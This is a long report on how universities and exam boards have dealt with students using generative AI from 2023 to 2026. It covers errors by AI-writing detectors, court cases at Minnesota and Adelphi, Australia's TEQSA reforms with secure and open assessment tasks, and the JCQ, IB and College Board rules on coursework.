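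The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. If those 600 made up half of all confirmed breaches, the total could be no more than about 1,200, and four in five referrals would have ended without a confirmed breach. But Broadley said only a quarter were dismissed. Either the ABC's total or its AI share was too high, as she maintains, or many cases ended in some other way, for example with a warning or a finding that staff filed under a different offence. ACU would not say how many students it had wrongly accused, so nobody outside the university can tell which explanation is right.

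ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective, more than a year after first learning of problems with it. Accusations continued, and in September a student complained online of being suspected of using AI because of how they had written a patient's heart rate. The student asked how else anyone was meant to write it.

### The expulsion at the University of Minnesota

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over a take-home exam he took in August 2024. Doctoral students must pass the exam before they begin a dissertation. TechSpot reported that Yang, who was travelling in Morocco, had eight hours to write three essays and could use notes and books but not AI.

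The four lecturers who graded the exam thought that Yang's answers did not match his earlier writing and contained ideas from outside the course. They put the questions to ChatGPT and got examples and phrasing nearly identical to his, according to the law firm LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). Yang denied using AI in a 35-page response. The university let him choose between accepting expulsion informally and having a formal hearing, and he chose the hearing.

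A panel of five staff and students heard the case. Yang's advocate questioned witnesses and tried to generate new ChatGPT answers in the room to challenge the comparison. The chair stopped the demonstration, saying the panel did not create new evidence during hearings. The panel unanimously found it more likely than not that Yang had used AI. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence, although the university had submitted an AI-probability score over Yang's objections. The panel relied on irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses, inconsistencies in his testimony and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. A vice provost upheld the expulsion, which also ended Yang's right to stay in the United States as a student.

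Yang sued in several courts. On 31 October 2025 a federal judge dismissed his claim for more than $4 million, finding that he had received notice of the charges, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. The dismissal was without prejudice, so he could file the claim again. On 2 February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals also ruled for the university. Some of his other lawsuits were still open that month.

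The appeal judges concluded that substantial evidence supported the panel's finding that Yang had cheated. Neither court decided that question for itself. The ruling shows that an American university does not need a detector to expel a student for using AI, but it leaves open whether a detector score alone would have been enough.

The evidence that replaced the score also had weaknesses. A match with ChatGPT's answers is convincing only if other candidates' answers match them less closely, since people who study the same textbooks use many of the same phrases and examples. The graders' ability to recognise AI writing is also open to doubt. In the University of Reading's blind test, markers missed 94% of the AI scripts, and in the Open University's study, trained markers wrongly suspected many more students. Yang's graders had an advantage over both groups because they knew his earlier work.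 The panel's conclusion is also stronger because several kinds of evidence supported it.

### The Adelphi University ruling

A student at Adelphi University in New York won his case five days before the Minnesota ruling. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, wrote an essay for a world civilisation course with help from a tutor provided by his support programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby told Oelze that he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but denied that AI had written the essay. His parents ran it through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

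According to Judge Randy Sue Marber's account in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Oelze then reported Newby to Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer, and recommended a three-hour course on avoiding such problems. Lacombe told Newby that Oelze had found him responsible, and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze told Newby by email that he had expected Lacombe's team to make its own decision, and that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. He advised Newby to object. Newby appealed to Lacombe, who refused the appeal two days later.

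The penalty was light, but Newby's parents learned that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported, and they hired a lawyer. Marber annulled the finding on 28 January 2026 and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record. She gave these reasons:

1. Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which everything else depended.
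2. Adelphi had not let Newby have an adviser of his choice, as its code of conduct promised.
3. Lacombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
4. Lacombe had issued the original decision and then ruled on the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

Contrary to a CBS News report, Marber did not find that Newby had worked without AI. New York courts consider only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, and she did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector was accurate or whether a university could rely on it. She did treat detector results that favoured the student as evidence Adelphi had to consider. One program gave a score of 100% and two gave 0%, so at least one was badly wrong, and Adelphi gave no reason for believing the first. Adelphi said it was "evaluating the court's decision", according to Newsday.

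Minnesota gave Yang a hearing before people who had not made the accusation, and Adelphi gave Newby nothing comparable. That explains the opposite results better than any difference in how the courts viewed AI detection. A university can therefore protect itself in court by improving its procedure, even if its evidence remains weak.

### Washington State and other switch-offs

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Staff had used Turnitin to check 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) told instructors that at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector had probably flagged about 1,485 of these assessments wrongly. That estimate is probably a little high even at that rate, because the rate applies only to work that students wrote themselves. If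 AI had written a fifth of the assessments, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 1,190.

Washington State's hearing records are better evidence because they describe real cases. The university did not allow a case to rest on a detector alone, but instructors brought such cases anyway. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the hearing board's AI cases ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector result. Some of these students may have used AI and been cleared because their instructor gathered no other evidence. Relying on a detector score can therefore let students who used AI go free, as well as lead to accusations against students who didn't.

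Davis, a vice provost, also objected that only instructors could see the score, so students could not notice a problem and explain it before the instructor became suspicious. He warned staff against using other companies' detectors, partly because uploading student work might breach privacy law, and against relying too much on their own judgement. People who often use AI recognise its writing better than novices do, but even experts can wrongly suspect 4% or more of human-written texts. Davis concluded that suspicion alone cannot justify a finding of misconduct either, and told instructors to redesign their assessments.

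Other universities had already made similar decisions. The University of Waterloo dropped the detector in September 2025. In the university's own tests, the program had more than once labelled human writing as 100% AI-generated. The University of Cape Town stopped using AI detectors on 1 October 2025. Its deputy vice-chancellor, Brandon Collier-Reed, said that they produced both false positives and false negatives and that relying on them put students' trust at risk (Nozulela, 2025, *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin’s AI Score*). Curtin University in Western Australia switched off Turnitin's detector at the start of 2026 but kept its text-matching software. The University of New England, also in Australia, stopped using AI detection too, and Southampton in England stopped using Turnitin.

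Davis listed six other large American research universities, including Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington, that had banned the use of Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases. By October 2026, the news agency AFP described the move away from detectors as a national trend in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026). Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Turnitin sees shift from AI detection to classroom use* that Turnitin's own research found institutions moving away from detection alone. Many educators wanted to know how and why a student had used AI, which a detector's percentage score does not show. Turnitin had a commercial interest in that finding because it also sells tools for classroom use.

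### The case for newer detectors

Many of the universities that stopped using detectors cited error rates from 2023 or from Turnitin alone, and some newer detectors have done much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and one free program on texts of many lengths and kinds, written by people and by several language models. The commercial detectors were more accurate than the free one, and Pangram's rates of false positives and false negatives were both close to zero.

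Jabarian and Imas also proposed that an institution choose a detector by setting the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, then comparing how much AI text each product catches within that limit. When they set the limit at 0.5%, only Pangram met it without missing much more AI text.

Such a detector would change the earlier arithmetic considerably. Suppose it catches 99% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, the detector would correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag 45, so about one flag in 23 would be wrong. If AI wrote only 200, the detector would correctly flag 198 and wrongly flag 49, so about one flag in five would be wrong. A panel should still want more evidence in the second case, but a flag would be a far better reason to investigate than it was in 2023.

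Defenders of the software can also point out that markers will still suspect students after a university switches it off, but will have to rely on instinct. If even experts wrongly suspect 4% of human-written texts, an accurate detector would accuse fewer honest students than markers would. A detector would also apply the same test to every essay, whereas a marker may look harder at a student whose English has suddenly improved.

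Universities should be cautious about applying these results to coursework. The Chicago test used reviews, news articles, fiction and similar texts, and a detector can perform differently on lab reports or on essays by second-language writers. Chatbot text is also harder to detect once it has been altered. Students now mix their own sentences with AI suggestions, often with permission, and no detector can determine whether a lecturer allowed that use. Colorado State's objection that neither the student nor the panel can check a flag against a source still applies when the error rate is lower.

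Turnitin has told its critics that they expect the score to do something it was not meant to do. It has warned since the launch that staff should not act on a score alone, and it recommends further scrutiny and human judgement. ACU and Washington State had similar rules, but staff at both still referred cases based on a score. The warning is sound, but following it requires busy lecturers to find time to collect evidence that the software does not provide.

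### Universities that still use scores

The University of Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector but tried to limit how staff use it. Its guidance, *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, advises them to concentrate on texts over 300 words and scores of at least 20%, and to judge the whole document rather than single highlighted sentences. It also asks them to consider whether the subject or the student's style tends towards formulaic writing. A high score is "not proof" of misconduct, and staff must consider other evidence before they report a student.

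The students' union advocacy service told Farrago, the student magazine, that there was "a lot of panic" in the months after the 2023 launch, with many allegations based only on a score. It said staff training and new policies in 2025 had improved matters, though it still considers the tool too unreliable to be the only basis for raising a concern. Melbourne's experience suggests that a university can reduce the harm from a detector without switching it off, if it trains the people who read the results.

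In 2024 and 2025, several Chinese universities began to limit the share of a final-year thesis that detection software could attribute to AI, commonly to between 15% and 40%. A student whose thesis exceeds the limit generally has to revise it before going further. Because the university does not need to accuse anyone or hold a hearing, it can apply the rule quickly to thousands of theses.

A limit of this kind makes passing depend on a detector's estimate. An honest student whose thesis scores too high has not been accused of anything, so she has no charge to rebut with drafts and notes, and she may have to rewrite her own sentences until the score falls. The score also depends on which detector the university has bought. Chinese universities mostly use domestic software, but a 15% limit requires more precision than Turnitin offers, since the company does not claim that its own scores below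 20% are reliable. The limit also does not separate good uses of AI from bad ones. A student could stay under it by having AI write only the conclusion, the part that most needs to be her own.

### British misconduct procedures in 2026

When a university stops using detector scores, or no longer treats them as sufficient evidence, more depends on how its staff question students and weigh their answers. In May, HEPI (2026) published a study of AI policies at 96 British institutions. No policy explicitly said that the institution trusted students to use AI responsibly, and many required students to make declarations, keep evidence of their work and submit to checks. The study also found that whether a policy appeared under misconduct or teaching in the rulebook showed its purpose better than its wording did.

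Fairbairn and Sokol (2026), in *UK universities’ academic misconduct procedures are not fair*, surveyed experienced lawyers and found them consistently sceptical that procedures were robust or that universities applied them evenly. Lawyers mostly see cases that students are fighting, so their views are better evidence of how procedures fail than of how often. The academics who run misconduct panels have come under pressure too. Nowak (2026), in *The procedures of investigating academic misconduct*, interviewed ten of them at one Russell Group university, and links what he calls unprecedented levels of misconduct to the growth and commercialisation of higher education as well as to AI.

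Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (November 2026) examined the misconduct procedures of all 140 British universities and found that they increasingly relied on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. All three kinds of evidence come from the student, so their value depends on how the university obtains them. A student may leave a declaration blank to conceal something or because she misunderstood the form. A viva held months after the deadline tests memory as well as authorship. A student who is frightened, or working in a second language, may agree to an inaccurate description of what she did. In the case of the student who looked up synonyms, the OIA could correct the supposed admission only because the university had kept a full transcript.

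## Australia divides assessment into supervised and open tasks, 2023 to 2026

Some Australian universities have tried to rely less on misconduct cases that begin with a marker's suspicion. They supervise certain tasks closely enough to establish who did the work, and assume that students may use AI in the rest. The national regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), has moved in the same direction since 2023, first by advising universities and then by asking them to account for their plans.

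### From principles to action plans

TEQSA registers Australia's universities and colleges and checks that they meet the Threshold Standards, the legal minimum for higher education. *TAFE Talks* (Ucnik, 2025), a presentation for TEQSA, lists the requirements most relevant to AI. Students should receive a degree only after demonstrating its learning outcomes, assessment methods must be able to confirm those outcomes, and providers must act against foreseeable risks to academic integrity. A university could therefore breach the standards by relying on essays that a chatbot can write, even if it handled every suspected case of cheating fairly.

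TEQSA began with advice that universities were free to ignore. At its request, Lodge, Howard and colleagues (2023) set out two principles in *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence*. Assessment should prepare students for a society in which AI is everywhere, and judgements about their learning should draw on several kinds of evidence. The panel already thought it almost impossible to detect AI reliably in finished work, and saw little value in blanket bans. It recommended securing assessment at a few important points in each degree, because supervising every task would cost too much.

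In 2024 TEQSA warned all 203 providers that it would ask them for action plans on generative AI, according to iTnews' *Australian higher education providers to be asked for GenAI action plans*. It formally requested the plans on 3 June and gave providers a month to submit them. TEQSA's *Artificial intelligence request for information* (2024) explained that a provider that repeatedly failed to submit an adequate plan might face a compliance investigation. Every provider replied, according to the University of New England's *TEQSA GenAI Strategy Toolkit Released*. But TEQSA had set no date for checking progress, offered no funding and allowed providers to write their plans with AI, so the replies are weak evidence of how many providers changed their assessments.

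TEQSA drew on these plans for a second round of advice, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, in September 2025. TEQSA called it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty and urged universities to focus on redesigning assessment. Some newer detectors make few errors, but even a perfect one would show only whether AI wrote a passage, whereas the Threshold Standards require evidence of what the student has learned.

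### What TEQSA has enforced

In May 2025 TEQSA announced that it would move from educating universities about AI to regulating them from 2026, according to the University of Sydney's *Navigating AI in Higher Education*. Two months later Ucnik said the agency would increasingly judge how providers managed the risk when it registered them or accredited their courses. The September document was only guidance, as UNE's *Assessment Architecture and TEQSA ‘Enacting Assessment Reform’* pointed out to staff, although many people had expected a Statement of Regulatory Expectations, a formal tool that TEQSA uses for systemic or emerging risks.

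In June 2026, TEQSA published guidance on developing students' judgement and critical thinking, the third resource in a series (TEQSA, *New resource for gen AI and assurances of learning*). In its August corporate plan, TEQSA (2026) said it would "increasingly focus on sector compliance approaches" to check how providers were responding to AI and other threats to the integrity of their degrees. The agency will have 14 more staff and A$2.7 million from a university levy in 2026-27, according to Future Campus' *TEQSA Unveils Plans For Expanded Remit* (2026), though it also regulates many other matters, from racism to university finances.

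TEQSA's legal powers are awkward to use. Norton (2026) explains in *TEQSA reform legislation* that TEQSA can shorten or cancel the registration of a provider that breaches the standards. Shortening it makes the provider reapply sooner but does not fix the problem. Cancelling a large university's registration would end the courses of tens of thousands of students. To impose a fine, TEQSA generally has to complete a compliance assessment, attach a condition to the provider's registration and then show that the provider broke that condition. A bill the government introduced in November 2026 would make compliance with the standards a condition of registration and let TEQSA order a provider to correct a breach within a reasonable time.

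TEQSA began four formal compliance assessments in 2025-26, Norton reports, but the total does not show whether any concerned AI. The agency's most regular opportunity to press a university is re-registration, and since mid-2023 it has asked applicants how they manage AI risks. Registration lasts seven years, according to the Digital Education Council, so a university that renewed in early 2023 might not have to answer those questions at renewal until 2030.

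### Secure and open tasks at Sydney

The University of Sydney has written its two-lane model into its assessment and integrity policies. Every task is either secure or open. Secure tasks take place in person under supervision, so staff can check who is present and what help they use. These tasks can still allow AI. For example, a lecturer could supervise students while they use a chatbot to analyse a document, and grade how well they spot the chatbot's mistakes. Open tasks are unsupervised, and the university wants them to resemble real work in the discipline and teach students to use AI responsibly.

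Lecturers have no way to enforce a ban on AI in open tasks such as essays, so the model treats AI as available in all of them.

For the same reason, it has no equivalent of the middle levels on a permission scale. A lecturer cannot check that students used AI only for outlining, just as she cannot check that they obeyed a ban. TEQSA warns that, in most cases, allowing any AI use "effectively permits its use for entire tasks". Danny Liu of Sydney, who co-wrote *Talk is cheap* with Corbin and Dawson, was also a core author of the TEQSA guidance. Lecturers can still advise students on good and bad ways to use AI in open work, as long as grades do not depend on following the advice.

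Sydney classified all its existing tasks as secure or open in 2025. It then asked staff to write an Assessment Plan for every degree, major and other component, showing which tasks test which learning outcomes. The plans are meant to show TEQSA that no student can graduate without taking the necessary secure tasks. Sydney scheduled the redesign of courses for 2026.

### A history unit before and after

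Suppose a lecturer grades the 120 students in a history unit on two essays and a take-home test. She could redesign the assessment under the two-lane model as follows.

| Task | Weight before | Weight after | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay, on the causes of a war | 30% | 20% | Open |
| Second essay, on a topic the student chooses | 40% | 20% | Open |
| Fifteen-minute discussion of the second essay | None | 30% | Secure, face to face |
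| Test on unfamiliar historical documents | 30%, at home | 30% | Secure, in a supervised room without AI |

The essays still let students practise reading widely and developing a long argument, and they can use AI for any part. The lecturer grades what they submit but no longer treats it as proof of what they can do alone. In the discussion, she asks why a student trusted one source over another, or what evidence would change the conclusion. The discussions take 30 hours of staff time, not counting preparation or record-keeping.

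Secure tasks now carry 60% of the marks, up from none, but this does not guarantee that everyone who passes has learned some history. If the pass mark is 50, a student who scores 90 on the open essays with a chatbot's help and 30 on the secure tasks still passes, with an average of 54 (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30). For her to fail on the weights alone, the secure tasks would have to carry more than two-thirds of the marks.

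TEQSA therefore describes the secure task in a unit as a hurdle, which a student must complete satisfactorily to pass the unit, whatever her other scores. A hurdle can prevent a student from passing through AI use alone, but it doesn't stop AI use from raising her grade once she clears it. If the same student improved to 55 on the secure tasks, she would average 69 and finish ahead of a classmate who scored 65 on everything without AI. Their transcripts would mislead an employer about which of them knew more history.

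### Three ways to secure a degree

A university also has to decide where in the degree to put its secure tasks. TEQSA describes three approaches, which it calls pathways.

| Pathway | How it works | Strengths | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the whole degree | Supervised tasks at several points test the outcomes of the degree as a whole | Follows students' development; needs fewer secure tasks; fits professional accreditation | Expensive to introduce; needs constant coordination; can restrict electives and transfers |
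| Within each unit | Every unit has at least one secure task that students must pass | Quick to introduce; lecturers keep control; easy to explain to employers | Dozens of tasks to organise; every lecturer must know how to secure one; can miss skills that span units |
| A mixture | Staff coordinate secure tasks across some groups of units, such as a major, and secure other units separately | Allows change in stages; suits large degrees with many specialisms | Students meet different rules in different units; important outcomes can fall through the gaps |

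If a degree has 24 units, securing each one requires at least 24 secure tasks. Staff planning across the whole degree might find that eight are enough. They could then go back to grading the history unit entirely on open essays, as long as students had to build a historical argument under supervision elsewhere, perhaps in a second-year seminar and again in the final year. TEQSA expects some existing supervised tasks to prove unnecessary, which would free money and staff for the rest.

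TEQSA considers the whole-degree approach the most comprehensive response to AI, because a degree certifies more than a set of separate units. Twenty-four secure tasks could all test essay-writing, with nobody responsible for checking whether a history graduate can carry out a research project. The approach grew out of "programmatic assessment" in medicine, where most students take the same courses in the same order. TEQSA found few successful examples in degrees that let students choose freely, and a student who changes major or transfers from another university could easily miss one of the secure assessment points.

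Another drawback of whole-degree planning is that a student who relies on a chatbot throughout her first year may not discover how little she has learned until a second-year checkpoint, after she has paid for a year of study. If her university secured every unit, she would find out within months. TEQSA suggests that universities which need quick reassurance can secure each unit as an interim measure while they plan more ambitious changes.

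### The University of New England's learning tasks

UNE introduced its own two-lane scheme, the Assessment Architecture, in the first trimester of 2026. In "assured" tasks, the university controls who takes part and which materials they can use. Everything else is a "learning" task, in which lecturers can discourage AI but not prohibit or restrict it. Sydney defines a secure task by physical presence and supervision, whereas UNE refers more broadly to a controlled environment.

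By default, every unit at UNE must include assured assessment. Where that is impractical or academically unsuitable, a school's education committee can approve an alternative, such as assured tasks at a few points across the degree. Humanities, arts and social sciences took this programme-level option, and most education courses also chose an alternative to the default. This suggests the unit-by-unit rule does not suit subjects that rely on long essays well.

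UNE set 18 February 2026 as the date for switching off Turnitin's AI detector, but kept the company's other features. Australian Catholic University had dropped the detector because it judged it ineffective. UNE no longer needed it to enforce a rule, because students could use AI freely in learning tasks and staff controlled the conditions of assured ones. That reason would apply even if the detector never made a mistake. Switching it off also removes the risk that a student will face months of investigation because of a score on an ordinary essay. The university does lose some information, since a lecturer who knew that a chatbot had written most of an essay might give the student different feedback.

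### Early evidence

There is little evidence on how well these schemes work. TEQSA based its account of the three pathways on universities' plans, a two-day forum and consultation with specialists. The account contains no figures for grades, failure rates, workload or student opinion under any of the pathways. Sydney's and UNE's descriptions of their schemes contain no results either. Because UNE started in 2026 and Sydney planned most of its redesign for the same year, an evaluation completed by now could cover only a few teaching periods.

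In November 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI use 'ignored' as Australia lauds surging success rates* reported that students' success rates had surged and that a record low share of first-year domestic undergraduates had failed to return the following year. Some people in the sector suspect that students are outsourcing their learning to chatbots. If they are right, success rates should fall in courses that introduce secure assessments that students must pass, and stay steady in similar courses that do not. A fall would not prove this, because students may also do badly at first in an unfamiliar kind of assessment. It would be more informative to follow the same students and see whether the gap between their marks on open and secure tasks narrows as they progress.

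TEQSA also asks universities how they check that students are not routinely compromising supposedly secure assessments. Its 2026 corporate plan mentions wearable devices among the new cheating technologies.

### Cost, exams and incentives

The designers acknowledge that secure assessment is expensive. Lodge and colleagues say universities can offset this by dropping supervision where it matters least. In one of their examples, a computer science department secures its final project by meeting students regularly to review their code, and finds the staff time by abolishing a first-year exam. In the other, a science faculty has exams in almost every first- and second-year unit but none in the third year, when it is supposed to certify what its graduates can do. It removes some of the early exams, adds one final-year exam for each major, and ends up with fewer exams in total.

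Neither illustration includes a budget. The trade works best when a university plans assessment across the whole degree, because one that requires a secure task in every unit must replace any first-year exam it drops with another supervised task. Small colleges have less to reallocate. When they asked TEQSA how it would allow for their finances, it replied that managing the risk was their responsibility. Elsewhere it suggested that institutions without enough resources start with the most urgent assessments.

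Cost pressures could also lead universities to bring back timed exams. Lodge (2025), in *From Compass to Map*, acknowledges that exams may confirm what students have learned without helping them retain it. TEQSA adds that a return to exams could worsen existing inequities, and lists oral presentations, in-class work and practical demonstrations as alternatives. These usually cost more. In the history unit, three invigilators could supervise all 120 students in a two-hour test for six hours of staff time, a fifth of what the individual discussions take. Marking would add to those hours, but a department short of money would still have a clear reason to choose the test.

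Open tasks raise a different worry, because a student can earn 40% of the marks in that unit with essays a chatbot wrote. Lodge and colleagues predict that students will see AI work as an essential part of their learning if lecturers teach it well and build it into meaningful tasks. They offer no evidence that this will be enough for a student with three deadlines in one week. Linking the open work to a secure task gives her a more concrete incentive, because she will have to defend the second essay in person. Wonkhe's focus groups in Britain are consistent with this, as students who expected to show their understanding in person described using AI to test themselves. The incentive is probably weaker when the next secure task is a year away.

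### Students who study online

Online students face the largest practical change. In 2023 Lodge and colleagues said that their principles applied to every mode of study, but accepted that online courses would face particular challenges. By September 2025 TEQSA was telling universities to scrutinise any task that students complete digitally or in their own time, partly because of deepfakes. It also told them to consider carefully the future of degrees that rely entirely on such tasks. In June 2026 TEQSA released a webinar on assuring online degrees.

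The University of Sydney expects all its online programmes to require some in-person assessment by 2027, and approves exceptions during 2025 and 2026 according to risk. It proposes using exam centres, partner institutions, or short residential courses that combine teaching with secure assessment. An exam centre in a regional city would help many students, but it would do less for carers who cannot leave home overnight or students living abroad, who often chose an online degree because they could not attend in person.

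## Examination boards and coursework, 2023 to 2026

Examination boards have fewer options than universities when they doubt that students wrote their own coursework, because they award grades for work done in schools they do not run. A university can change the task, question the student or add a supervised test, as Sydney and UNE have done. In England and Wales, most pupils take GCSEs at about 16, and many go on to A levels at about 18. Several competing boards, including AQA, OCR, Pearson and WJEC, offer these qualifications. The boards agree common rules through the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), and a government regulator, Ofqual, oversees them in England.

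### Why boards depend on teachers

An examination board never meets the student, so it relies on a teacher to supervise the coursework, usually mark it, and sign a form confirming that it is the student's own work. A moderator from the board then checks the marking. The teacher knows the student's ordinary writing far better than a lecturer with 120 students could, but also has an interest in good results. The board has to apply the same rules to schools with six history students and schools with sixty, so it cannot demand checks that only a well-staffed school could carry out.

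Boards cannot easily drop coursework. Under the regulators' principles, which appear in JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)*, a subject should use coursework only where nothing else can validly test essential knowledge or skills. (The official term, "non-examination assessment", also covers performances and some practical work.) If a board removes coursework, the grade becomes better evidence of who did the work, but in principle it no longer covers the whole subject.

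### JCQ's rules on AI

JCQ published its first AI guidance in spring 2023. It told schools to have students do some coursework "under direct supervision", as Booth reported in *ChatGPT*. Under the rules in force since September 2026, students can normally use AI for research and planning, but they must submit the following with their work:

- the name of the tool and the date it produced the content
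- a copy of the prompts and the output that nobody can edit, such as a screenshot
- a short explanation of how they used it

They must also acknowledge the sources that the AI tool drew on. Spelling and grammar checkers are allowed, but AI translation tools are not.

Acknowledging AI use protects a student from a malpractice charge, but JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) tells markers not to reward any part of the work in which AI, rather than the student, met the marking criteria. JCQ gives credit only for what the student did independently, whereas the upper levels of a permission scale let a student earn marks for directing a chatbot well. Under JCQ's rule, a student who declares a chatbot's paragraph loses marks they would have kept if they had hidden it and nobody had noticed.

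The student must also sign a declaration that the work is "their own unaided work", even after attaching screenshots of a chatbot's answers. In August 2026 the boards rewrote the AI wording on the forms for English coursework to make the rules clearer, according to Pearson's *Updated non-examination assessment authentication sheets for all English qualifications* (2026).

### One history project, from first draft to signature

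A 17-year-old writing A-level history coursework on the causes of a war might start at home by asking a chatbot which historians disagree and why. The rules allow this if she keeps a record, but her teacher will know about it only if she hands the record in.

Under JCQ rules, teachers must not give students outlines or section headings written for their task, and must record any help beyond general advice so that the marking can take account of it. A chatbot can produce the headings in seconds, and the only record stays in the student's account. In one OCR case, a student told investigators that using ChatGPT was no different from asking a teacher, whose help had been "too infrequent". That argument fails because the rules would not have allowed a teacher to write the answers either.

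The teacher has the best chance of noticing chatbot use at the first draft. He can compare the draft with essays the student has written in class, look up the references and ask her why she trusts one historian over another. Eduqas' *Guidance for teachers preventing AI misuse in assessments* recommends short discussions of this kind and having students do part of the work in class. JCQ also advises teachers to check that each stage continues naturally from the last. That check would expose a student who turns up with a finished essay and no notes, but not one who had a chatbot write the first draft and then revised it herself over several weeks.

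A pupil who finishes her coursework at home could have AI rewrite every paragraph. Her teacher might spot an abrupt change of style. In *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, says teachers also increasingly see submissions that are much longer than they expected. If the pupil asks the chatbot to match her earlier essays and keep to the usual length, neither sign will appear.

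When the coursework is finished, the student and the teacher each sign a declaration. The teacher's confirms that the work is solely the student's and was done under the required conditions. A teacher who cannot confirm this must refuse the work and record a mark of zero. The teacher does not have to prove cheating, so doubt alone can harm the student's result as much as a proven offence would. The board's moderator then sees the essay without knowing the student, much like the markers in the Reading test.

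If the teacher catches the problem before the student signs, the school deals with it and does not have to tell the board, but after she signs the school must report her.

### What the boards did in eight cases

Once a school reports a student, the board can impose anything from a warning to disqualification and a ban from future exams. JCQ describes eight students whom boards penalised.

| Qualification | What the board found | Penalty |
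|---|---|---|
| A-level history | Student submitted a ChatGPT text, by mistake according to the student | Disqualification from the A level |
| A-level history | Student used ChatGPT to improve some passages and write others | No marks for the coursework |
| Enterprise and marketing (two students) | Students used AI for parts of their coursework | No marks for the affected parts |
| Extended Project, a piece of independent research | Several sections contained unacknowledged AI text | Disqualification |
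| A-level art and design | Student translated research notes with DeepL and did not acknowledge it | No marks for the component |
| Criminology diploma | Student copied AI-written notes into a supervised assessment | Loss of marks for one section |
| GCSE religious studies | Student used AI on a laptop during an exam | No marks for the affected components |

The criminology student received one of the lightest penalties but failed the whole diploma, because it requires a minimum mark on every criterion. Even when a board applies the same penalty everywhere, the results can differ greatly depending on how each qualification adds up its marks.

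Six of the eight students admitted using AI, so the cases show little about how boards decide disputes. Only the religious studies student denied it. An examiner had noticed American spellings and unusually sophisticated language, and a detector gave a high score. The investigation found that the school had left the laptop connected to the internet. This strengthened the case because the student could have used AI in the exam room, but it also meant that the school had failed to secure the exam.

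JCQ lets schools use detectors as one part of the evidence and suggests that a second detector may help. However, the 2023 test on non-native writers showed that several detectors can make the same mistake.

### The International Baccalaureate and the College Board

In 2023 the International Baccalaureate (IB), which offers a school diploma in many countries, decided to let students quote ChatGPT in their essays if they credited it, The Independent reported. The IB said in its statement on ChatGPT that a ban would be "an ineffective way to deal with innovation". News coverage made the policy sound more permissive than it was. Glanville, the IB's director of assessment, explains in *Artificial intelligence in IB assessment and education* that the IB does not regard work as the student's own if AI produced any part of it. Students can quote a chatbot as they would quote a book, but the quotation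 does not count as their writing. The IB's position is much the same as JCQ's and has the same weakness, because both depend on students to reveal what they used.

The College Board runs Advanced Placement (AP), a programme of university-level courses for American high-school students. At first it banned all use of AI in AP assessments, even for brainstorming, a policy GovTech contrasted with the IB's approach. For AP Seminar and AP Research, two courses built around students' own research, the College Board now asks whether a student used AI to bypass the work, and it requires teachers to check as the work progresses.

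College Board's *AP Capstone Policies* describes these checkpoints. In AP Seminar, the teacher holds short conversations in which students explain their thinking. One takes place during their research, and students writing the longer individual argument have another once they have an outline. In AP Research, students attend progress meetings and keep a portfolio of their process. The teacher must then affirm, "to the best of their knowledge", that the final submission is authentic.

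According to College Board's *Why is student work flagged for unacceptable use of generative artificial intelligence*, a student gets zero for a component if they do not complete its checkpoints successfully or if the teacher cannot verify their work. A student whose work has been flagged can submit a version history with dated edits, notes from the checkpoints, or a statement from a teacher who watched the work develop.

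Checkpoints have a practical advantage over JCQ's advice to consider a discussion, because every student has one. Teachers do not need to suspect anyone first, and students who are quiet or write unusually well face the same questions as the rest. Checkpoints are weakest at the end of the project. In AP Seminar the last required conversation comes at the outline stage, so a student who understands her argument could still have a chatbot write it up. The board learns that she did the thinking, which may be what it most wants to know in a research course, but it cannot be sure that she wrote the prose.

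### What the malpractice figures count

Ofqual's figures for 2024-25, reported by FE Week (2026), were its first to separate AI from other plagiarism. They cover vocational and technical qualifications that count in school performance tables, and functional skills courses in practical English, maths and digital skills. About three-quarters of plagiarism cases in the vocational and technical qualifications (320 of 420) involved AI. In functional skills the share was 93%, but that was only 50 cases.

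Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* records 5,025 student cases of all kinds in summer 2025, which is 2.5% fewer than the year before and about three for every 10,000 entries for an exam paper or piece of coursework. Phones and other smart devices accounted for 2,225 of them, according to Ofqual's *Thousands of students risk their qualifications by taking phones into exam hall* (2026). A teacher who reads a suspiciously fluent essay lacks the clear proof that an invigilator has on finding a phone in a pocket, so the number of recorded cases of each is weak evidence of which kind of cheating is more common.

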